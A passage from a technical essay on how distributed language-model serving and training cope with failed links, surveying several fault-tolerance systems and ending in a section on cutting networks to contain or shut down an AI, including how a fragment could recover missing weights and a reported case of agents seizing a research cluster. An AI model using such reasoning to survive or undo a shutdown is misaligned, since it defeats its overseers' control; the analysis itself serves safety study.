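Premise 4 is that the cut-off side cannot restore what it lacks. In the five-machine example, this was false for B and D, which held only the second half of the model but could still reach a disk that stored the whole model. In a real system, a fragment also needs software that can restore the missing part from such a disk. Most serving software handles a fault by stopping and restarting, which often works badly after a network cut.

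### The first seconds after a link fails

Suppose 32 GPUs run one copy of a mixture-of-experts model, and the link to one of them fails. The other 31 finish their current attention step, send their tokens' activations to the experts, and wait for results from those on the disconnected GPU. The software can't distinguish a late result from one that will never arrive, so it needs a time limit, after which it treats the GPU as lost.

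The communication library, the software that moves data between processors, largely determines what happens next. Sun and colleagues compare three libraries. Gloo, which coordinates the servers' main processors, reports an error and invalidates the whole group, and all the remaining processes abort. NVIDIA's NCCL, which moves data between GPUs, may report an error or stall. Recent versions let a program form a smaller group afterwards, but the program must rebuild everything that depended on the old group. DeepEP, a library for expert parallelism, can report the fault but keeps using the list of GPUs it received at the start.

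Zhang and colleagues explain that in many systems the whole instance then restarts, including the healthy processes. The processes reload their weights and recompute all the unfinished conversations.

A network cut itself destroys nothing, but restarting in response discards the attention caches and clears the weights from the accelerators' memory. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow*, note that a failed instance typically reloads its weights from remote storage. If that storage is on the far side of the cut, the fragment ends up with less of the model than it had before the restart.

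Zhang and colleagues estimate how long users wait. Leaving out a small term for the prompt, the formula is

restart time + tokens already generated × layers × time per layer

In a test of Mixtral-8×7B, a model with 32 layers, on 16 GPUs running vLLM, a restart took 24 seconds and each layer took 0.58 milliseconds per token. If a fault comes 1,000 tokens into an answer, restarting and regenerating those tokens takes 24 + 1,000 × 32 × 0.00058, or about 43 seconds. A system that has kept the text can recover faster by processing those tokens all at once, like a prompt.

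Operators regularly deal with such faults. The 18% chance that at least one of 40 servers is down assumes that each is unavailable for about seven minutes a day. Li and colleagues cite one failure every 7.9 hours in clusters of 1,024 GPUs. At that rate, a group of 320 GPUs would have a failure about once a day, and a group of 32 about every ten days. These are mostly failures of single parts, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a network splits in two.

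If the service has other instances, they take over the failed one's work. In *LUMEN*, Cao, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated four instances of Llama 3 70B and made one fail. Until it had reloaded, the first token took 4.7 seconds on average instead of 1.2, and each further token took 225 milliseconds instead of 139. Only 2.7% of the requests in that period had been running on the failed instance. The rest were slower because three instances were doing the work of four.

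### Repairing a group of experts

EEP, the system that Sun and colleagues built, avoids the restart. They tested it on DeepSeek-V3, with four eight-GPU servers generating the text. In EEP, a group of GPUs is valid if three conditions hold:

1. The GPUs send data only to GPUs that are active and reachable.
2. Every expert is on at least one active GPU.
3. The recorded instructions that the GPUs replay for each token match the current group and the current places of the experts.

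The third condition comes from CUDA graphs, which are recordings of a GPU's instructions. The software records the whole sequence once and the GPU replays it, which saves time compared with sending the instructions one by one. The recording fixes the memory addresses where each operation finds its data and, in ordinary systems, the list of partner GPUs. Losing one partner makes the recording wrong, and a new recording can take minutes to make. EEP keeps the list in a table at a fixed address, so the software can change the entries without making a new recording.

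Suppose one of the 32 GPUs fails. Every GPU has a counter for each partner, which goes up when data from that partner arrives. If a counter does not go up for one second, the GPU marks that partner as inactive in its table and carries on without it. This restores the first condition.

The software then works out which experts are missing and assigns them to the remaining GPUs. It can get their weights from three sources, and uses the fastest one available:

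- The newly assigned GPU may already hold a duplicate of the expert.
- Another GPU may have a duplicate, which it sends over the network.
- If no GPU has one, the weights come from the servers' RAM. The four servers together hold one full backup there, with about 167.5 GB in each.

Finally, the software updates the tables so that the recorded instructions send tokens to the experts' new locations. EEP does not save the requests that were running when the GPU failed, so users have to resend them. A replacement process can start by itself, load its weights, and join the group between two tokens.

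Sun and colleagues killed between 1 and 16 GPU processes at a time. They report interruptions of 6–21 seconds in their introduction and roughly 6–11 seconds for the repair itself in their detailed results. A full restart took 348 seconds. When one GPU failed, the system paused for 11 seconds for the repair and later for 8 seconds when the replacement joined.

Killing 16 processes removed half of the GPUs, much as a cut down the middle of the network would, but this test was easier than a real cut. Killing a GPU process does not erase the backup in the server's RAM or break the server's network link, so the surviving processes could presumably still reach the whole backup.

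A cut that put two servers on each side would split the backup as well. If there are no duplicates, and each expert's backup is equally likely to be on either side wherever its GPU copy is, each side would lack both the GPU copy and the backup of a quarter of the experts. The operator could prevent this by keeping the full backup, about 670 GB, in every server. That is a lot of RAM but realistic, since the servers Zhang and colleagues rented for their tests had 3 TB each.

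### Rebuilding the group, or routing around the fault

ReviveMoE, which Li and colleagues built at Huawei, briefly stops the whole group but skips most of a restart.

1. A monitor reports a failed accelerator, and all the others pause.
2. The conversations on the failed accelerator move to others. Their attention caches are gone, but the text is still in the server's RAM, so the new accelerator processes the prompt and the partial answer together as one long prompt.
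3. If the failed accelerator held experts, the software uses duplicates. If there are none, it can turn an attention accelerator into an expert accelerator and load the missing weights from disk, or carry on without those experts.
4. The software renumbers the remaining accelerators and sets up communication between them again.
5. It loads instructions that the operator compiled in advance for a group with one accelerator fewer.
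6. All accelerators undo their unfinished changes to the cache records, return to the start of the interrupted token, and continue.

Recovery took 10.2 seconds on 80 accelerators running DeepSeek-V3, compared with 83.1 seconds for a restart. When the weights had to come from disk, recovery took about 53 seconds, including 41 seconds to load them.

Step 5 could cause trouble after a network cut. Compiling the instructions from scratch took 12.9 minutes, and Li and colleagues avoided this delay by preparing instructions for the loss of exactly one accelerator. If a cut leaves a group of 43 of the 80 accelerators, probably no one has prepared instructions for that number. Even a fragment with all the weights might then need another 13 minutes to compile them.

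Tarragon, from Zhang and colleagues, avoids pausing the whole group in systems that run the attention steps and the experts on separate GPUs. Each attention GPU has a table that lists one or more locations for every expert. If an expert GPU does not respond, the attention GPU sends it a short test message. If it does not respond to that either, the attention GPU sends the token's row to another GPU with the same expert. That GPU returns the same result because it has the same weights and receives the same row.

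The second location is often a "shadow expert", a duplicate that sits unused in spare GPU memory until needed. Tarragon also copies each new piece of the attention cache to a separate server while the model runs, so that if an attention GPU is lost, another can load the cache from there.

In a test of Tarragon with Mixtral-8×7B on 16 GPUs, text generation stalled for 0.3 seconds when an expert process failed and 0.4 seconds when an attention process failed. A system that restarted everything stalled for about 64 seconds. Without failures, Tarragon's throughput was within 2.8% of the other system's.

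The main drawback of shadows is the memory they use. Zhang and colleagues give the size of one DeepSeek-R1 expert as about 2.5 GB, so shadows of all 256 would take up 640 GB, nearly as much as the whole model at 8 bits. A system can survive the loss of one GPU with a few shadows, but to survive the loss of any half of the expert GPUs, it would need something close to a second copy of the model, suitably spread out.

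### Borrowing a part from another instance

A single failed device in a tensor-parallel group can also stall a request and force the system to recompute its cache, according to *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026). But *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that kept serving requests on an eight-GPU server when up to three of the GPUs had failed.

KevlarFlow, from Qian and colleagues, repairs a pipeline by using servers from other instances. Suppose a service has four instances, each with four servers in a row, and the third server of instance 1 fails. With ordinary software, the other three servers sit idle, although they still hold their layers. KevlarFlow connects them to the third server of instance 2, which then works for both instances. The calculation for randomly scattered copies assumed that parts from different instances could be combined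 like this.

Qian and colleagues tested KevlarFlow with Llama 3.1 8B on up to 16 rented servers in four American data centres, with gigabit connections to the public internet. Recovery took 30 seconds, compared with 10 minutes in other work they cite. Each instance was in a single data centre, so a server borrowed from another instance would often be in a different one, and the repair would need the links between sites. If those links were cut, each site could still run its own complete instance, but a site that then lost a server would have no other instance to borrow from.

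The repair times below come from different models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | What failed | Time to recover | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEP | 1 to 16 of 32 GPUs | 6–21 s | 348 s, full restart |
| ReviveMoE, no weights to load | 1 of 80 accelerators | 10.2 s | 83.1 s, restart |
| ReviveMoE, weights from disk | 1 of 80 accelerators | about 53 s | 83.1 s, restart |
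| Tarragon | 1 of 16 GPU processes | 0.3–0.4 s | about 64 s, restart |
| KevlarFlow | 1 server in a pipeline | 30 s | 10 min, from other work |

### When both sides are still running

EEP and ReviveMoE explicitly exclude network partitions. Li and colleagues add that partitions are difficult to handle quickly even in typical distributed systems. Tarragon treats a machine behind a broken link as if it had crashed, and it assumes that all parts of the system eventually agree on which machines have failed. Cao and colleagues list partitions among the causes of failure but treat the result as the loss of an instance that has to reload.

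The experiments stay within these limits. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues killed processes, and Li and colleagues simulated the failure of one accelerator. Published tests in which a cut leaves two working groups of machines, each with part of the same model, are hard to find, so how these systems would behave in that case has to be inferred from their designs.

When the network is cut, the machines on each side register the others as failed, so the two sides no longer agree on which machines are working. In a database this is dangerous because both sides might accept contradictory changes, such as each selling the last seat on a flight. A language model in ordinary use is less vulnerable because its weights do not change. If both sides manage to repair themselves, they become two identical models with different users. The worst likely conflict is that both continue the same conversation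 in different ways.

A more serious problem is that many of these systems rely on a single controller. ReviveMoE has a central engine, Tarragon has a central orchestrator, and LUMEN, built by Cao and colleagues, has a central controller. After a cut, only one side has the controller. Tarragon's attention GPUs could still use the tables they already have, so a side with every expert might run for some time without the orchestrator. It could not add new machines, though. In ReviveMoE, the side without the engine could not start the recovery.

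This is a limitation of the software, and operators can fix it by keeping a spare controller on each side. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* describes a step already taken in that direction. Version 0.9 of llm-d, a program for managing many instances, can run several copies of the component that assigns requests to them. This protects request routing but does not reassemble an instance whose parts have been separated.

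### Petals

The volunteer network Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues presented in 2023, had no central controller. Its servers belonged to strangers who could switch them off at any time, so the software had to cope with machines disappearing. The servers listed the layers they held in a distributed hash table, a directory spread over many machines.

Petals stored the state of each conversation in two kinds of cache. Each server kept the usual attention cache for its own layers, and the user's computer kept the activations sent to each stage of the pipeline for every token so far. In OPT-175B, these activations take 24 KiB per token, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 25 megabytes for each stage.

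Suppose three servers hold layers 1–20, 21–45 and 46–70 of a model, and the middle one disappears. The user's computer removes that server from its list and looks for another with layers 21–45, or for several that cover them together. It then sends the activations it stored for all the earlier tokens. The new server runs them through its layers to rebuild the missing attention cache, and text generation continues from the same token. The other two servers keep their caches, so they don't need to recompute anything.

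Borzunov and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. One restarts the text from the beginning after every failure, and the other stores no attention cache and recomputes all earlier tokens at each step. They ran a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion weights, split into four stages. The failure rate is the chance that sending activations to the next stage fails, and the speeds are in tokens per second for texts of 1,024 tokens.

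| Failure rate | Restart from the beginning | No attention cache | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 0.01% | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1% | not finished within an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

Restarting after a failure rarely works for a long text because any of its many transfers can fail. With four stages and 1,024 tokens, there are about 4,096 transfers. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999^4096, or about one in 60. When nothing failed, Petals was slower than restarting, which the team attributes to Petals' less mature code.

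The experiment ran on four GPUs in one computer, and each failure was a simulated reset. The failures were many, short and independent, and a replacement was always available. A network cut, by contrast, is a single lasting failure that removes many servers at once, perhaps including every server that holds certain layers.

Petals had a second mechanism for that situation. Each server regularly checked whether the network would be faster if that server held different layers. It switched only if it predicted an improvement of at least 20%, because every switch erased the attention caches for the layers concerned. If all the servers with layers 21–45 disappeared, the network could not produce any text, so the predicted improvement from restoring those layers would far exceed 20%. Some of the remaining servers would then load them.

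Borzunov and colleagues tested rebalancing in a simulation of 206 virtual servers, each with room for 1 to 10 of BLOOM-176B's 70 layers. The number online varied between highs of 100 to 110 and lows of 15 to 25. At the lows, the servers together had room for roughly 80 to 140 layers, or one to two copies of the model. When servers picked their layers at random and never changed them, most of the time the network could not form a complete pipeline. With rebalancing it always could, and its speed usually stayed within 10–15% of the best possible.

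This is strong evidence against premise 4, because servers with the wrong layers can load the right ones. But in a real cut, a fragment would need the missing layers on a disk on its own side or a connection to a website that hosts them. The simulated servers had no GPUs, and the simulation didn't test a cut that also blocked access to the weights.

A part that is cut off would also need enough memory to hold the whole model. The 14 servers in the transatlantic test used consumer and workstation GPUs with about 244 GB of memory in total, going by their standard sizes. BLOOM-176B takes up about 176 GB at 8 bits, the precision the team used. If the links across the Atlantic had failed, at most one side could have held the model, and neither could have if the memory was split evenly. At 4 bits, the model would have taken up about 88 GB, so both sides might have been able to hold it if each had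 access to the weights.

### After Petals

*Parallax* (2025) describes a newer system of the same kind. Its developers tested it on real volunteer machines, with models of up to tens of billions of weights, and report that it ran faster than earlier decentralised systems. They criticise Petals for not scheduling requests globally. A scheduler that considers all the machines can choose better routes, but if it runs in only one place, a network cut leaves the machines on the other side without it.

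*PlanetServe* (2025) also describes a network of machines that organisations and individuals contribute, but each machine that answers requests has at least one complete model and handles each request alone. This limits the size of the models, but a network cut can't leave any of these machines with only part of a model. A cut could separate some of them from the committee of machines that checks whether the others behave correctly, but they would still have everything they need to produce text.

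### What a fragment needs for a repair

To recover, a fragment that lacks part of a model needs a reachable copy of each missing part, enough memory to hold those parts, and software that can form a new group from the remaining machines. The copies can be stored outside the accelerators. EEP uses the servers' RAM, and ReviveMoE can use a disk.

If a cut splits DeepSeek's 144-GPU unit for generating text in half, the 72 GPUs on one side have ample memory for the whole model but lack about half the experts. The missing experts take up roughly 320 GB at 8 bits. If one of the servers on that side has the full model on a disk that reads 7 GB per second, loading them takes about 46 seconds. Preparing the software for a group of 72 could take much longer.

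If no machine on that side has the missing experts on disk, the repair fails, however much memory is free. But even one surviving link to the outside could supply them. A gigabit line overlooked when the network was cut would deliver 320 GB in about 43 minutes. The repair needs the line only for this one transfer, whereas expert parallelism would need it for every token.

### Repair by people and by AI systems

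Programs make all the repairs above automatically, following rules their developers wrote in advance. This makes the repairs fast, but each program can handle only the failures its developers anticipated, usually the loss of one or a few parts.

A human operator has more options. After a cut, someone could find a backup of the weights, choose a layout that needs fewer machines, and start a new instance. Based on measurements by Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues, restarting and compiling might take about 20 minutes for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Noticing the problem, finding out what is missing and writing a new configuration would probably take longer. If remote access ran over the failed links, someone would also have to go to the machines in person.

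None of these experiments tests whether an AI system could do the operator's work. A stopped instance cannot repair itself, because it produces no text and so cannot issue commands. Another working model would have to make the repair. It could be a smaller complete model on the same side of the cut, another instance of the large model, or a model elsewhere that can still reach the fragment.

Current agents seem able to do some of the individual steps. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI gained full control of a research cluster, which is arguably harder than copying files and starting programs on machines they are allowed to use. But the models behind those agents ran normally throughout, on machines that were still connected. To test the repair directly, researchers could give an agent that runs on a small local model a group of disconnected servers, with all the weights of a large model somewhere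 on their disks, and see whether the agent can get the large model running.

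## Training across several sites when the link fails

A model that answers users has fixed weights, so two copies on opposite sides of a network cut stay identical however long the cut lasts. But training changes the weights many thousands of times. When two sites train one model together, both copies need the same changes, and the sites cannot exchange them without a link. The run then cannot continue as before, even if all the machines are still running and each site holds every weight.

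When the link fails, the operator can stop one site, stop both, or let each keep training its own copy, which produces two different models. A theorem about databases explains why no program can avoid this choice.

### The CAP theorem

Suppose two sites, North and South, both store the number 0.50. The link between them fails, and then a user at North changes the number to 0.47. South has not received the change, so when a user there asks for the number, it can either return 0.50, which is out of date, or withhold an answer until the link returns.

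The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that every such system faces this problem. Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved that no system can have all three of these properties:

- Consistency: a read that begins after a write has finished returns the value from that write or a later one.
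- Availability: every working machine that receives a request eventually answers it.
- Partition tolerance: the other two properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

The theorem is named after the initials of the three properties. The proof assumes that a system has all three and derives a contradiction. After the cut, availability forces North to complete the write and South to answer the read. South has received no messages, just as if nobody had written anything. In that case the correct answer would be 0.50, so South must answer 0.50 now too, which breaks consistency. Gilbert and Lynch show that clocks do not help, because a timer lets South detect that a message is missing but not recover its contents.

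The proof assumes that someone writes a new number. If nobody does, 0.50 stays correct and both sites can keep returning it. A model in ordinary use is in this position because its weights stay fixed, whereas training keeps changing them.

### Quorum and split-brain

Many databases are designed to stay consistent by letting part of the system stop. Each site gets a vote, and a change counts only if sites with more than half the votes, called a quorum, accept it. Two separate groups cannot both have more than half the votes, so at most one side of a cut can keep making changes. If a cut separates one of three sites from the other two, the pair continues and the single site stops. If there are only two sites with one vote each, both stop, unless the operator has given one an extra vote or put a small tie-breaking machine somewhere else.

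Without a rule like this, each side may assume the other has failed and continue alone, which engineers call split-brain. This can leave a database with contradictory records that someone has to reconcile, or a training run with two models that have the same name but different weights.

Unlike a bank balance, which is either right or wrong, a model can be equally good with many slightly different sets of weights. A training run can therefore tolerate some inconsistency between sites, although the most common training method allows none.

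### Synchronous data-parallel training

In data-parallel training, several groups of machines each have a copy of the model and train it on different text. Suppose there are two sites, North and South, and one of the model's weights is 0.50. Each site processes its text and calculates a gradient for that weight, which measures how fast the model's error would rise if the weight increased. North's gradient is 0.2 and South's is 0.4. The sites exchange gradients and average them to get 0.3. Each site then multiplies the average by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result from the weight, so both end up with 0.47. Real training does this for billions of weights at once and repeats it for every batch of text.

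If the link failed before the exchange and each site used its own gradient, North would get 0.48 and South would get 0.46. The sites would then be calculating gradients for different models. Ordinary software prevents this by waiting for all the gradients before taking a step. Like much serving software, it also aborts the whole job when it loses one participant (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026), so by default a cut between two sites stops both.

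When the job stops, each site usually still has its own complete copy of the model. But to save memory, many operators use techniques such as ZeRO and FSDP to divide the weights among the data-parallel groups, so that each group stores only a share and fetches the rest when it needs them. If an operator divided the weights across both sites in this way, each site would have only half of them after the cut.

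### What failures cost in practice

Training jobs often lose machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that during the training of a model with 65 billion weights on 480 GPUs, the failure of a single GPU forced the whole job to restart. The team kept four spare servers, swapped one in after each hardware failure, and relaunched the job from its last saved state.

Meta had the same problem at a larger scale when it trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 occurred about once every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The job ran on 16,384 GPUs, so there was one unexpected interruption per 5.8 years of GPU time. Automated recovery still kept the run training more than 90% of the time, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That paper also cites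 ByteDance's system ByteRobust, which achieved 97% on 9,600 GPUs over three months. ByteRobust detected 38,236 explicit failures in the same period, about 18 an hour, so its count presumably includes many faults that did not stop the job.

Network faults inside a data centre often slow a job without splitting it, because operators install spare links. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that network trouble slows 40–50% of large training jobs, by 15–35% on average.

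Google loses less time to each failure by letting the training run continue on fewer machines. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that divides its TPUs, Google's own accelerators, into groups called slices. When a slice fails, the others reorganise within tens of seconds and continue at about 97% of the run's normal speed until it returns. Waiting for replacement machines would take ten minutes or more. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but it was still computing 93.4% of the time. Reorganising took up about half of the remaining time, or about 48 minutes a day, which is enough for four interruptions an hour at 30 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the same interruptions would have taken 16 hours a day.

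That run also spanned several data centres. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes it as synchronous data-parallel training on multiple pods of 8,960 chips. Private high-speed networks can therefore support an exchange between sites at every training step, at least over the distances Google chose.

A cut between data centres would be harder to handle than a failed slice. The chips on both sides would still work. If each side had its own controller, each could drop the other and continue training. A single controller, or a quorum of several, would prevent this by allowing only one side to continue.

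### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. It contains all the weights, so it is a complete copy of the model at that moment.

To resume training, the operator also needs the state of the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. A checkpoint therefore stores three numbers per weight. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint for a model with 72 billion weights takes up 864 GB, compared with 144 GB for the weights alone at two bytes each.

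The K2 team saved 360 checkpoints during its run. Frequent saving limits the work a restart has to repeat and produces more complete copies. *Gemini* (2023) describes a faster method used for Google's first Gemini models. The system kept redundant copies of the training state in the machines' memory and, after a failure, restored the lost part from an intact copy. This raised the share of time spent on useful training from 85% to 97% for the largest job.

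If a cut leaves neither site with all the weights in its accelerators, a site can restart only if it can still reach a checkpoint, as with the storage server in the five-machine example.

### Many local steps, one exchange

Synchronous training needs a fast link as well as a reliable one. For a model with 72 billion weights, the gradients take up 144 GB at two bytes each. Two sites connected at 2 gigabits per second would need almost ten minutes to exchange them after every step.

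Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site take many steps by itself before it communicates. One round goes as follows.

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own text for a fixed number of steps, using AdamW.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference to the others.
4. The sites average the differences.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the old weights, and all sites start the next round from the result.

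Suppose a weight starts the round at 0.50, and after several hundred steps it is 0.44 at North and 0.40 at South. It has fallen by 0.06 and 0.10, an average of 0.08, so simple averaging would set it to 0.42 at both sites. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the changes from earlier rounds.

In tests with eight groups of machines, DiLoCo matched synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. Douillard and colleagues also found that it tolerated machines becoming unavailable during the run. A short break in the link would do no harm if it fell between two exchanges, when the sites have nothing to send each other. But the original method waits for every site at the end of a round, so a longer break stops the run.

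### Training without waiting for every site

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the waiting. They apply the CAP theorem to training by analogy and argue that training should give up consistency to gain availability and partition tolerance.

Their system has several learners and one synchroniser. Each learner is a group of accelerators with its own copy of the model, while the synchroniser runs on ordinary processors and holds the official weights. The synchroniser divides the weights into 24 parts and updates one part at each step. It collects that part from the learners that are ready, averages the changes, giving more influence to learners that have processed more text, and sends back the result. Each learner overwrites its copy of the part and never stops training to wait for an update.

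The synchroniser needs a minimum number of learners for each update, which the team calls a quorum and usually set to one. Unlike a majority, a quorum of one would not stop two sides from both making official changes. Only having a single synchroniser prevents that. In a test with eight learners of unequal speed, a quorum of one also lowered the average score on text tests to 51.4, compared with 54.4 when the synchroniser waited for all eight. The team raised the score to 55.3 by adding a short grace period in which slower learners could still contribute.

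To test the system against failures, the team simulated up to 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average, about six times the rate in Meta's log. The table shows the share of machine time spent on useful training.

| Simulated chips | Synchronous, full stop after a failure | Synchronous, continues with fewer slices | Decoupled, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
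| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The failures hardly affected quality. The team trained real models with 5 billion weights while simulating the failures of 1.2 million chips. The decoupled model averaged 69.8 on the text tests, and the synchronous one averaged 69.7.

A learner that misses only a few updates can catch up as new ones arrive. After a longer absence, it copies another learner's weights and optimiser state, losing anything it had learned alone. It stores the updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards.

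*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), an announcement, reports that training continued when whole learners failed, and that the learners later rejoined. This resembles losing a site, but the failures were simulated hardware faults, whereas a cut-off site would still be running. The team's definition of partition tolerance is also weaker than Gilbert and Lynch's, since it requires only that training continue despite an unstable or slow network. The synchroniser has one part for each learner, and these parts exchange data. If an operator spread them over several sites, a complete cut between the sites would split the synchroniser too, and its updates would presumably stall until someone reconfigured it.

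### The largest runs between sites and over the internet

Google tested the decoupled method by training a model of 12 billion weights with eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard, training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. The Decoupled DiLoCo team calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because an operator planning a synchronous run would arrange for more bandwidth.

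Other groups have trained models on machines with many different owners. The largest such model described so far is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, a fifteenth as many as Mistral Large 4. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant had at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and a complete copy of the model. In each round, participants trained locally for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the weights. They compressed these changes more than 146-fold by sending only the largest ones and rounding them to two bits.

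| Run | Weights | Participants | Each participant holds | If a participant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 14 at a time | the whole model | the others continue |
| Google's test | 12 billion | 8 learners in 4 regions | the whole model | the others continue |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 17 per round on average, at least 70 in all | the whole model | another takes its place |
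| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days | one of seven pipeline stages | others with the same stage take over |

Covenant replaced lost participants quickly because more people took part than it needed. On average, 24 participants submitted changes in each round, and the system used changes from about 17 of them. The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 scored by Meta's LLaMA 2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text.

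The participants shared their changes by uploading them to the storage service Cloudflare R2, and a program called a validator chose which ones to use. A participant who lost contact with either would have dropped out of the joint run, even with a perfect connection to every other participant. But each participant had a complete copy of the latest model, and Lidin and colleagues have also published intermediate checkpoints. Cutting the links would have ended the collaboration without making any of these copies unusable.

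Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained with their system Agora, comes closer to leaving useless parts, because they divided the model into seven pipeline stages and each contributor's GPU held only one. Programs called trainers sent each batch of text through one machine per stage and bypassed machines that failed. Contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, joined 669 times and left 607 times.

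However, each stage had several copies. If about 60 machines were online, which is close to the difference between those two figures, each stage had eight or nine copies. With eight copies of each of the seven stages, the formula for randomly scattered copies gives a given side of an even cut a 97% chance of having every stage. Half the network would therefore probably have had the whole model, even though a single contributor's part was useless alone.

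Avraham and colleagues want to build on this so that nobody can ever extract all the weights from such a network, and Goertzel has a similar aim. But in the Pluralis-8B run, the company's own services saved checkpoints, so the company presumably had a complete set of stages in storage.

Experiments on models with about a billion weights also tested missing communication directly. Machines holding the same stage of the model periodically averaged some of their weights, and training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of them took part. It recovered fully once the software removed the failing machines from the group. If a cut separates half the machines from the rest, each half might therefore train badly until its software removes the other half from the group.

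### A link lost for a day

Suppose North and South each have ten groups of eight GPUs, and every group holds a complete copy of a 72-billion-weight model. They follow Covenant's schedule, in which a round takes just over 21 minutes and each group processes 11.8 million tokens per round. The link fails at noon on Monday, just after an exchange, and returns at noon on Tuesday. During the outage, each site could complete 68 rounds, or 2,040 local steps, on about 8 billion tokens. Covenant's whole run was about 140 times as long.

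| Decision | North on Tuesday | South on Tuesday | Work when the link returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | Monday's model | Monday's model | none |
| South stops | Monday's model plus 8 billion tokens | Monday's model | South copies North's state |
| Neither stops | Monday's model plus 8 billion tokens | Monday's model plus 8 billion other tokens | choose one model or merge them |

Stopping both sites wastes a day of computing but needs no repair. If only South stops, it has to fetch North's weights and optimiser state afterwards. These total 864 GB, which takes just under an hour to transfer over a line of 2 gigabits per second.

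If neither site stops training, the operator has two complete models on Tuesday, each slightly better than Monday's and usable on its own. The operator could merge them as DiLoCo does, by subtracting each site's weights from Monday's, averaging the differences, and applying the average. But sites normally train for 30 local steps between merges, and these have trained for 2,040. Lidin and colleagues state that INTELLECT-1's interval of 100 steps already made the model somewhat worse.

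Averaging also weakens what each site has learned. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the changes from different learners are almost at right angles, so the average of two changes of equal size is only 0.71 times as large as either. The method therefore averages the sizes and directions separately, which keeps the full size. This worked well in experiments where the synchroniser merged some of the weights at almost every step, but that is only weak evidence that it would work for models that have trained separately for a day.

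Merging leaves North's and South's models intact, so the operator can test the merged model at little risk. If it predicts unseen text better than both originals, both sites continue from it. If not, they can copy North's model to South and train it on the text that South used, which takes the two sites half a day working together.

If the link never returns, each site can finish the training alone in about twice the time. How useful its model is until then depends on when the link failed. If it failed in the first hours of the run, both sites would have a complete copy of the model, but it could hardly write a sentence.

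## Cutting the network to contain or shut down an AI

Operators usually want their systems to survive a network cut, but people have proposed cutting the network on purpose to stop an AI system that is doing harm or has escaped its operator's control. Whether that would work depends on what they mean by stopping it.

### Containment, shutdown and removal

Suppose a model runs on a server in a locked room, and the server's disk stores the model's weights. Pulling out the network cable contains the model, which keeps running but can no longer spread or affect anything outside the room. Switching off the server shuts the model down, but anyone who switches the server back on can restart the model from the weights on the disk. Removing the model means deleting every copy of the weights, including any stored elsewhere.

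Deleting a model's weight files is not enough while the model is running, because the weights remain in the accelerators' memory and a program could write them back to disk.

Removing every copy is not feasible for many models. Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, for example, and nobody can trace everyone who has. Even OpenAI at first overlooked a version of its own research models in July 2026. A more realistic goal is lasting shutdown, in which copies may survive but nothing restarts them.

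Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes containment from threat neutralisation. He plans for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. Containment comes first, and it allows the AI to survive but not to operate freely. Threat neutralisation means making sure that the AI is no longer a threat, and it has to happen before anyone lifts the containment. If people restore the network without doing this, an AI that survived can operate freely again.

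### Three more premises

The four-premise inference concludes that a cut leaves only useless parts. Even where this is true, it does not make the cut an off switch. That takes three more premises:

5. Someone can make the cut.
6. The cut lasts as long as necessary.
7. Nothing restarts the model afterwards.

Premise 5 is hard to satisfy because someone has to notice the problem, know which links to cut, have the authority to cut them, and act before the harm is done. They also have to find every link, because one forgotten link may be enough to bring in the missing weights.

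*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar assumptions behind the common reply that people can always switch a computer off. The reply assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The last assumption also bears on premise 6, since people are unlikely to keep the network cut for long if doing so disconnects hospitals and banks.

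Premise 7 is the hardest for a network cut to satisfy, because the cut destroys nothing and reconnecting the site reverses it. An operator can therefore recover from isolating the wrong site, but reconnecting the right site would also undo the shutdown.

### Three imagined systems

The effect of a cut depends on how the operator, or the AI itself, has placed the model across machines. The table compares cutting a site off from the outside world with cutting the connections between machines inside the site.

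| System | Cut at the site boundary | Cut inside the site |
|---|---|---|
| One copy split over ten distant machines | The model stops | The model stops |
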